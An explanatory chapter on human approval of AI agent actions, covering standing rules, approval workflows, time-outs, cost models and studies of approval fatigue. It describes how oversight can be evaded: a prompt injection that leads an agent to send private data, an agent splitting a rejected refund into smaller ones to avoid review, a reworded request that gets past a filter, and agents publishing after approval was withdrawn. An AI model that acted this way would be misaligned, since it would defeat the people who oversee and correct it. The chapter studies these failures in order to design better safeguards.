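### When people write their own rules

A user can state her rules in advance instead of leaving them to be guessed. Yan tested whether this protects people better than asking them about each action. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, including sorting the inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading her private messages.

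One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. A third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

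| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for the greater chance of a false positive when making several comparisons, the first difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the second did not (p = 0.068).

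The rules didn't clearly save time either. They cut approval requests by about 40% compared with approving everything, but the estimated time saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people write their rules only once. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so those with weaker protection apparently didn't notice it.

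Yan preregistered the study, publishing the planned outcomes, exclusions and analyses before collecting the data. Both preregistered directional predictions failed. Standing rules did not reliably take less time than approving every action, and they did not match people's earlier stated preferences better than automated review did. Blocked overreach was also a planned outcome, but Yan later added the correction that covers it.

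### How "ask" rules let overreach through

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask". Only 26 blocked or allowed actions in advance (16 "never" and 10 "allow"). The group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to approval requests, and participants explicitly approved 133, which brought the number of overreach actions that ran to 148.

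The written rules on their own stopped more overreach than they let through, and the damage came from the answers to approval requests. If the rules group had approved requests at the same 40.3% rate as the approve-everything group, it would have approved about 80 instead of 133, and the two groups would have blocked nearly the same share.

Some of the difference in approval rates is probably due to who was answering. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private data got no requests about it, so the high approval rate came from the more permissive people who remained. This can't explain the difference in overreach blocked, because that comparison also includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

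Yan's design can't establish why people with standing rules approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, so a request seemed like a formality. The study didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess.

Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, even if it did no harm. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but all 31 people in the rules group who received that request approved it, as did 88% of the approve-everything group. The airport call doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because without it the rules group still approved about 61% of overreach requests and the approve-everything group about 32%. For reading private messages, the rates were 74% and 35%. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant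 should handle eight example actions. In the rules group, 56 approval requests were for actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

The choice of "ask" is understandable, since three of the four categories mixed necessary and unnecessary actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing necessary. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known that no legitimate request would come up.

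Yan suggests letting people write narrower rules as they go. After someone has approved several messages to the same person, the assistant could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. This partly meets the objection from Salerno and colleagues, because the user has to confirm the rule and the software no longer treats the approvals themselves as one. Yan also suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, which actions they would have to approve. The study tested neither idea.

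### How far to trust the result

Participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day, with none of their own money or data at stake. People might guard their real bank account more closely, or they might get tired after weeks of requests and approve even more. The three groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study compares whole designs and can't isolate the effect of writing rules. The automated reviewer sent every overreach action to the participant, which is the best a reviewer of this kind could do, and one that let some through would have protected people less.

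Yan worked alone, without access to an ethics review board. Participants gave informed consent, and the assistant took no real actions. Recruitment is a more serious concern for the result. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was smaller, and these later participants could have differed from the earlier ones. But the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the finding, because the gaps were slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points from the approve-everything group and 19.0 from the automated-review group. That sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

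### When the software misreads a tool

In the study, Yan had already assigned each action to the right category. A real system would have to infer that a tool named "purge" deletes things. Yan built a proxy in which Claude Sonnet 5 labels each tool's consequences from its name, description and input format, and tested it separately on 120 tools that three people had labelled.

Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions. On the other 100, the model's action labels matched the human ones exactly for 69% and got the main action right for 90%. Simulated "never" rules then failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model reported low confidence reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five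 received different action labels across runs.

The set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the miss rate on an ordinary collection might be lower. But none of the descriptions was written to deceive. A malicious server could describe a tool that deletes files as one that tidies them, and the proxy checks only the description. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to act as a security boundary on its own. A person who does commit to "never" may therefore get less protection than the rule is supposed to provide.

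### What this implies for an organisation's rules

Yan's result concerns consumers who write rules for their own assistants. It gives no direct evidence about rules written by an organisation's security staff, who have advantages that Yan's participants lacked. Staff can examine what a job requires before they decide, so they could discover that booking a trip never involves reading private messages and ban the assistant from reading them without disrupting the booking. They can also write much narrower rules than four broad categories allow. Most importantly, a user can't override a denial that someone else controls. None of these studies measured how well security staff use those advantages.

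The result is more relevant where an organisation's own policy requires the agent to ask for approval. On GitLab's platform, for example, the user answers these requests, as Yan's participants did. Experts may also write policies that often require approval. In the VeriWeave study, the researchers' policy sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to a person. An employee who keeps receiving harmless requests like these may be quick to approve a harmful one.

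## How an approval request works and when to send one

The refund policy returns "ask" for a 120-dollar refund, so the runtime holds the call until a supervisor decides. Most agent frameworks pause calls in similar steps, and each step can go wrong.

### From the rule to the resumed run

A rule triggers each approval request. LangChain lets a developer list the tools that need a decision and add a test on their arguments, so the shop could pause only refunds above 50 dollars. GitLab's always-allow, always-ask and always-deny modes apply to whole tools. By default, read-only tools run without approval, while tools that write or delete need it. But GitLab also documents that tools with no configured rule run without approval, which seems to contradict those defaults, so an administrator should set the mode of every dangerous tool explicitly.

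IBM's CUGA agent writes code that calls tools, and Shlomov and colleagues put the approval check between writing the code and running it. Software scans the code for tools on the approval list and pauses if it finds one. In their demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to drop a database, but the run stops until a person confirms. A check at this point may come before the arguments for the tool calls exist. If the code loops over flagged orders and refunds each one, the approver could see the loop instead of a list of refunds. An operator can also set CUGA to approve automatically, without a person.

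Because an answer may take hours, the framework saves the agent's state, including the conversation and the pending call. The software then has to find the person who can approve the call. In GitLab's design that person is the user in the chat, but the shop has to reach a supervisor outside the conversation.

GitLab's approval card shows the tool's name, a description of the action and two buttons. For a refund, the supervisor also needs the amount, the order and the receiving account, and sometimes evidence about the agent's earlier steps.

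LangChain allows four answers to an approval request: approve, edit, reject and respond. The supervisor could edit the refund from 120 dollars to 90. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large change may lead the model to change its approach and call the tool again. "Respond" is for tools used to ask a person a question, and the model receives the person's text as a successful tool result. If the supervisor used it to refuse the refund, the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

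If the operator rejects the 120-dollar refund, the agent may split it into three 40-dollar refunds, each small enough to run without approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. To enforce the second kind of rejection, the runtime would have to turn it into a rule, such as no further refunds on this order.

When a run resumes, LangChain tests the tool's arguments again. If the test no longer requires approval, the tool runs and the framework ignores the person's answer, even a rejection. For example, if someone raises the shop's limit from 50 to 150 dollars while the supervisor is reading the request, the customer gets the refund even if she rejects it. In LangChain's underlying library, the interrupted step also restarts from its beginning, so a message sent just before the pause could go out twice.

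### Time-outs and unattended runs

A paused LangChain run waits indefinitely for an answer. *ClawGuard* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, gives each request a configurable time limit. If no answer arrives in time, the runtime blocks the call and logs the event. Cloudflare's expense-approval example waits up to seven days and records who approved the expense. Auth0, a company that sells login and identity services, allows between one second and five minutes.

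A five-minute limit on an approval request is enough for someone waiting to complete a purchase, but a supervisor in a meeting would miss the request. A seven-day limit gives her time to answer, though the order may have changed by then. Whatever the limit, an unanswered request should be treated as refused. Otherwise an attacker could get approval by triggering the request at night, when no one is likely to answer.

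Some agents run when nobody is available to answer an approval request. GitLab does not enforce any of its three tool modes, including always deny, when an agent runs on a CI/CD runner, a machine that builds and tests software automatically. Only the runner's own permissions apply, so an agent may still be able to use a tool there that is banned in a developer's session. An operator can restrict the runner's credentials or send approval requests to someone's phone. If neither is possible, any tool call that needs approval has to be denied.

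### Approving a call, not a tool

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares two ways of approving an email reply. In the first, Alice approves the next use of the send tool, whatever its arguments. A planted instruction then makes the agent send her private data to an attacker, and the approval covers that call. The call also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's real reply. In the second, she approves the exact arguments of her reply, so an injected call gets through only if it would send that same reply.

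A runtime can enforce the second version by computing a digest, a short fingerprint $H$, of the tool $t$ and the arguments $a$ that the approver saw. It runs the call only if

$$H(t, a_{\text{run}}) = H(t, a_{\text{approved}})$$

If the supervisor edits the refund, the digest has to cover her version.

A tool call's effect can change after approval even if its arguments stay the same. For example, someone may rewrite `cleanup.sh` after an operator approves running it but before it runs. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent then did, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy.

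Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment the receiving service makes the change. The service requires a live approval for that exact action and confirms that the facts behind the approval still hold. The same approval must meet both conditions. Suppose a supervisor approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and she approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. A service that checked the two conditions separately would find that the first approval is live and the second matches the current version, and would allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

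In one experiment, coding agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result to a production site after the owner had withdrawn approval without telling them. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all twelve of these publications. A service that also checked whether approval still stood accepted none, and in eleven cases the agent published to a test site instead, the fallback named in its instructions. The models themselves were a poor safeguard. In a related test, all five mostly went ahead when they were not notified of a withdrawal, even when they could have looked it up. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average, but like any enforcement point, it covers only the actions that reach it.

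### Approving once or always

Many products offer "always approve" as well as "approve". OpenAI's agent toolkit stores the choice with the run and still applies it when a paused run resumes. Auth0 instead ignores earlier grants and requires a new answer to every request.

A standing approval for a whole tool recreates Alice's problem and makes it permanent. Santos-Grueiro proposes recording the scope of the "always" and checking each exact call against it, including all its arguments. "Always allow refunds" would fail this test, while "always allow refunds up to 120 dollars on order 1182" could pass. The button then creates a narrow policy rule, which the interface should show before the person confirms it.

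People differ in how much blanket permission they want to give. Of the software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees gave blanket permission but kept certain commands and credentials off limits. A policy engine in which denials override permissions would protect those exceptions even if the user later answered "always" to an approval request.

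### Proving who approved

A click on an approval card shows only that someone with access to the session clicked. If the agent operates the user's browser, it may be able to click the card too. For a large payment, the shop may want proof that a particular person approved it.

Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes how to request approval on a separate device. The agent's server sends Auth0 a request that identifies the approver and, optionally, the details of the action. Auth0 returns a reference number, which the server uses to keep checking for an answer, and sends a notification to the approver's phone. If she approves, Auth0 issues the access token the agent needs. As long as the agent has no other credential for the service, it cannot act without her approval, even if its runtime fails to hold the call. Auth0 recommends notifications in its app over email, which is more exposed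 to phishing.

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys, presented a joint design for approving AI agents' actions. According to the vendors, IBM's agent proposes an action and a "consent engine" decides whether it needs a person's approval. Routine actions proceed without it, but a person must approve a transfer above a set amount, a payment to a new business partner or a release of critical software. In IBM's example, Auth0 sends a request to approve a $500,000 transfer to Vendor X, and the approver confirms by touching her security key.

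The touch proves that somebody used the registered key. A colleague who borrowed the key could also approve the transfer, unless it requires a PIN or fingerprint as well. The touch doesn't prove that the approver read the amount either. The vendors offer no test results on either point. Kaul, an IBM partner who co-wrote Yubico's version of the announcement, goes too far in presenting the touch as cryptographic proof that a specific, verified person was present and authorised the transfer.

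The design also depends on tying the approval to the action. Auth0 checks only that the details belong to a permitted type and leaves any further checks to the service that receives the token. If the payment service doesn't compare the amount and payee with the approved details, an agent could use the token to pay someone other than Vendor X.

### How much one request should cover

A request can cover anything from one call to a finished piece of work.

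| Unit | What the approver judges | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | One call and its arguments | Payments, deletions, outgoing messages | Frequent interruptions |
| Stage | Work since the last check | Long tasks in which errors carry forward | Actions within the stage have already run |
| Whole plan | Intended steps, before any of them run | Catching a misunderstood goal | Many arguments are still unknown |
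| Finished result | The completed work | Drafts and code awaiting review | Too late for irreversible actions |

Plan approval would suit an inbox cleanup like Yue's, because the plan could list every message and the runtime could restrict the agent to that list. A travel plan is harder to enforce because nobody knows the fare until the agent has searched. Approving "book a morning flight" lets the agent choose the price, so the booking still needs a price limit or its own approval request. Plan approval also depends on people reading plans closely enough to reject bad ones.

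One approval request can cover several related actions. OpenAI's toolkit can combine a mouse movement with the click that follows it, which makes sense because the movement means nothing alone. LangChain can either list all the calls from one model turn in a single request or pause for each call separately, and it recommends separate pauses for new agents. With separate pauses, if a person answers several requests at once and one answer is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear unanswered. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time, so the shop would pay two refunds.

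Reviewing the finished result interrupts people least. About half of Salerno and colleagues' survey respondents (52.3%) check an agent's work this way, though 69.2% also step in while it is working. Software developers can often wait until the agent finishes, because they can discard a bad code change before anyone uses it.

### Scheduling checks within a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of stages as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result looked wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

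The model turns this pattern into expected time. Suppose the user last confirmed the work at step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from then on is

$$T_{ij} = t_c + q_{ij}T_j^{*} + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} e_m\left[(m-i)t_d + t_f + (j-m+1)t_r + T_{m-1}^{*}\right]$$

Here $t_c$ is the time to check the work, $t_d$ the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake, $t_f$ the time to explain the fix, and $t_r$ the time the agent takes to redo a step. The probability that every step since $i$ is correct is $q_{ij}$, and the probability that the first mistake occurs at step $m$ is $e_m$. The shortest expected time from step $j$ to the end is $T_j^{*}$. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check for every starting point. In a five-step example whose first two steps are the least reliable,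 the user who has confirmed step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The model's checks cut the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

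The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because it comes from 144 pairs of trials that all contained a mistake. By the accuracy figures the team gave the model, the agent would finish about a third of its tasks without a mistake, and on those runs the extra checks only add time. A more accurate agent would have more such runs. The experiment also compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show that people do better with the algorithm than with a simple check halfway through.

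The model also assumes that the agent can repair any mistake by redoing the work. This is reasonable for a shopping cart before checkout but wrong for a payment or a leaked document. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### When asking pays

For a single action, the operator can compare the loss that a request prevents with the cost of making it. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is harmful and $L$ the loss if it is. Without a request, the expected loss is $pL$. A reviewer who stops a share $c$ of harmful actions reduces it to $p(1-c)L$. But each review costs $r$, and the reviewer wrongly denies a share $f$ of harmless actions, each worth $V$. Asking is cheaper when

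$$p(1-c)L + r + (1-p)fV < pL$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times c \times L > r + (1-p) \times f \times V$$

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and would cost 10,000 dollars. A review costs 50 cents, about 30 seconds of work at 60 dollars an hour. The reviewer wrongly denies 2% of harmless actions, each worth 20 dollars. The right-hand side, the expected cost of asking, is then 0.90 dollars. Asking is worthwhile if the reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions ($c = 0.136$), which prevents an expected loss of 1.36 dollars, but not if the reviewer stops only 5% ($c = 0.05$), which prevents 0.50 dollars. The formula and values are illustrative, except the two values of $c$, which come from measurements of reviewers.

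The break-even point is a catch rate of about 9%. Yan's participants did far better, but overreach was common in that experiment, and people may be less alert when only one action in a thousand is harmful. An operator can also make asking worthwhile by sending fewer harmless requests, which raises $p$. Even at a catch rate of 5%, asking is worthwhile if about one request in 550 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that each extra request may make the reviewer less attentive to all the others, so a request that seems worthwhile on its own can still make the whole system worse.

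Nor does a positive answer mean that the action is safe, because the rule compares asking only with allowing. Denying every such action has a cost too, namely the value of the harmless ones. The expected costs in dollars per action are:

| Choice | $c$ = 0.136, $L$ = 10,000 | $c$ = 0.05, $L$ = 10,000 | $c$ = 0.05, $L$ = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10,000.00 |
| Ask | 9.54 | 10.40 | 9,500.90 |
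| Deny | 19.98 | 19.98 | 19.98 |

When an action could lose 10 million dollars, the rule strongly favours asking for approval over allowing the action. But a reviewer who misses 95% of harmful actions leaves nearly all of the risk, so denying the action is far cheaper than asking.

This calculation is even less reliable when losses are irreversible. Averaging losses makes sense for a shop that can absorb an occasional bad refund, but not for a company that one mistake would bankrupt. If nobody can put an upper limit on $L$, for example because an agent could publish medical records, almost any tiny value of $p$ justifies a request, but that doesn't make the request adequate protection. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Their design blocks the most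 dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones run, and sends only the rest to a person.

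## How well people judge approval requests

Asking a person for approval is worthwhile only if that person stops enough harmful actions, and people tend to stop fewer as requests pile up. A supervisor who has approved thirty ordinary refunds without a problem learns to expect that the thirty-first, which looks the same, will be fine too. Reading each request takes effort, but it makes a difference only on the rare occasion when something is wrong. The resulting decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

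### Older research on warnings and automation

Security researchers knew this pattern long before AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of browser warnings and security dialogues in which people paid less attention to a message the more often they had seen it, which psychologists call habituation. Studies of Android users found that they paid little attention to the permissions apps requested and often didn't understand them.

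In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns workers into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later findings that people monitor a reliable system less closely and may show automation bias, accepting its recommendations without looking for evidence of their own.

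The right remedy depends on the cause. Sending fewer requests should reduce habituation. It would do less about automation bias, which can lead someone to approve even the first request because the agent is usually right. It wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what a command does, however alert they are.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on approval requests for agents. It also announced that a language model would by default review Claude Code's actions in place of the user. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it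 did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
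|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the automated reviewer alone.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer model missed, refusing 6 of 116 (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (14.6%). An operator who relies on people to catch the model's mistakes would want them to do better on the commands it missed. Perhaps those commands also looked less alarming to people. The post doesn't include the commands' text, and if the testers saw only a few different commands, one or two of them could account for the gap.

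This calculation doesn't cover a design in which the automated reviewer sends only doubtful cases to a person. She would then see few requests and know that each had raised a concern, so she might examine them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Fatigue explains only part of the failure

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

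This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The post doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the vendor chose the timing at random. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, and they would have a low catch rate at any point in the session. Some of the drop could therefore be due to which testers were still answering late in the session.

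The early rate is arguably the more worrying one, because testers who had seen relatively few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, eliminating fatigue would leave most of the misses. The testers may have been in the habit of clicking "approve" in other products, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

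Cutting the number of requests is therefore a weaker remedy than it seems. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates this remedy by assuming that each prompt in a ten-task session makes the operator more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of policies for when to ask changed with how strong this fatigue was assumed to be. The paper concludes only that fewer prompts help if the important ones remain.

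### How far the result carries over

The 95% confidence interval for the testers' catch rate is roughly 12 to 16%, so sampling error is small. It is less clear how closely the test resembles ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and an engineer about to wipe her own database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, if anything.

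Their expertise matters too. They are described as "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. Someone who rarely uses a command line could miss a dangerous command through lack of knowledge, and a study of experienced developers would show fewer of these mistakes.

The post also reports the dangerous commands that got through in this test, but not how often the testers or the software refused harmless ones.

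Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify a change to the product. In its post, Anthropic doesn't identify who chose the commands, and the test would favour the model if they were commands it recognises easily. No one seems to have replicated the result independently. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but points out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

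The comparison is also with typical reviewers, and careful ones may do much better. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August result doesn't contradict this, because a group that catches 13.6% overall can include a minority of very careful people. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

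People did much better in smaller experiments. Participants asked to approve every action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of overreach, and those who saw a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of unsafe requests. But more than a third of requests were bad in one study and half in the other, and no participant answered more than 18 requests. People plausibly miss more when bad requests are rare and the session is long, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Anthropic's figure is probably a better guide to long coding sessions than to a supervisor who approves a few large refunds a day.

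### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many click through by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this. With $p$, $c$ and $f$ as in the cost calculation, the share of requests denied is

$$pc + (1-p)f$$

The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because telling good reviewers from bad ones requires knowing which requests were harmful. Suppose 3% of requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer denies exactly those and approves 97%. Now suppose only one request in a thousand is harmful, and a reviewer denies 13.6% of the harmful requests and about 3% of the harmless ones, the latter because she would rather do the task another way. She also approves about 97%, but she misses most of the harmful requests.

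The rate has also risen, from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. People may have become less attentive, or the agent may now propose fewer bad commands. The people answering may also have changed, because users could hand their approvals to the automated reviewer starting in March.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because plans come up less often and concern the user's goal. But plans are also more likely to need changes, and a user may reject one just to get a revision. If plans deserve rejection more often, the gap between 39% and 3% overstates the difference in attention.

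### When people turn the questions off

The figures on skipped prompts are easier to interpret because someone who turns prompts off has chosen not to review each action. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Others write rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for the shell, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule that allows every Python command also lets the agent delete files or send data elsewhere.

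The post leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limits. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users have such a rule.

OpenAI found the same habit in internal use of its coding agent, Codex, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI also offers an automated reviewer as the remedy, so it too has a stake in the finding.

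*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports can't show how often review works, because a deletion that someone stopped leaves no damage to report.

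People who skip prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. Interrupting is useful when an agent is slowly going wrong, but much less so when a single command can delete a database before anyone can react.

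### How practitioners decide

Many people check some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their 115 survey respondents about permission requests and let them select several answers. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so for requests they didn't expect. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

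This is a sensible way to use limited attention if people can tell what kind of action they are approving. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, finds that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. Someone who checks every deletion may approve `python3 setup.py` even if it deletes files, because the prompt doesn't mention deletion. Checking the file name, as 31.8% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents do, wouldn't help here.

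The interviews by Salerno and colleagues also show why they advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but after seeing many similar requests "stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought because a deadline was near. A third felt that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In a log, all three would seem happy with the actions, and software that learned from their clicks could turn approvals made in a rush into a standing permission.

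These answers are self-reports from people recruited through professional contacts and social media. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, respondents probably describe themselves as more careful than they are.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), a different team from the one that built the permission predictor, ran a larger survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

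Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't replace close review of approvals, because an agent can send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the code. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, did seem to help. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

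Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Perhaps these developers let agents do more kinds of work, which would expose them to more incidents and more prompts. The survey can't show whether this is the reason, and its sample is not representative. The team kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

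### Better displays and false confidence

If raw commands are part of the problem, clearer information should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser. They studied how people check an agent's work, which differs from approving a single action but depends on the same ability to notice a mistake.

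In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants found the log of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant reading the log believed it, but the cart held only two.

For the last study, the team built a display that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the agent's assumptions, all linked to the evidence. Each participant judged eight finished results, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one.

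| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, based on counts of wrong results caught that were calculated from the paper's reported averages. The small gain in accuracy came from people mistakenly rejecting two fewer correct results. People who accepted a wrong result also became more confident in it. With only 12 participants, the estimates are rough, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

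The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. By contrast, people approved fewer unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' ledger, which takes its facts from a separate monitor. The studies differ in many ways, but a summary plausibly helps people catch an agent's mistakes only when it doesn't repeat them.

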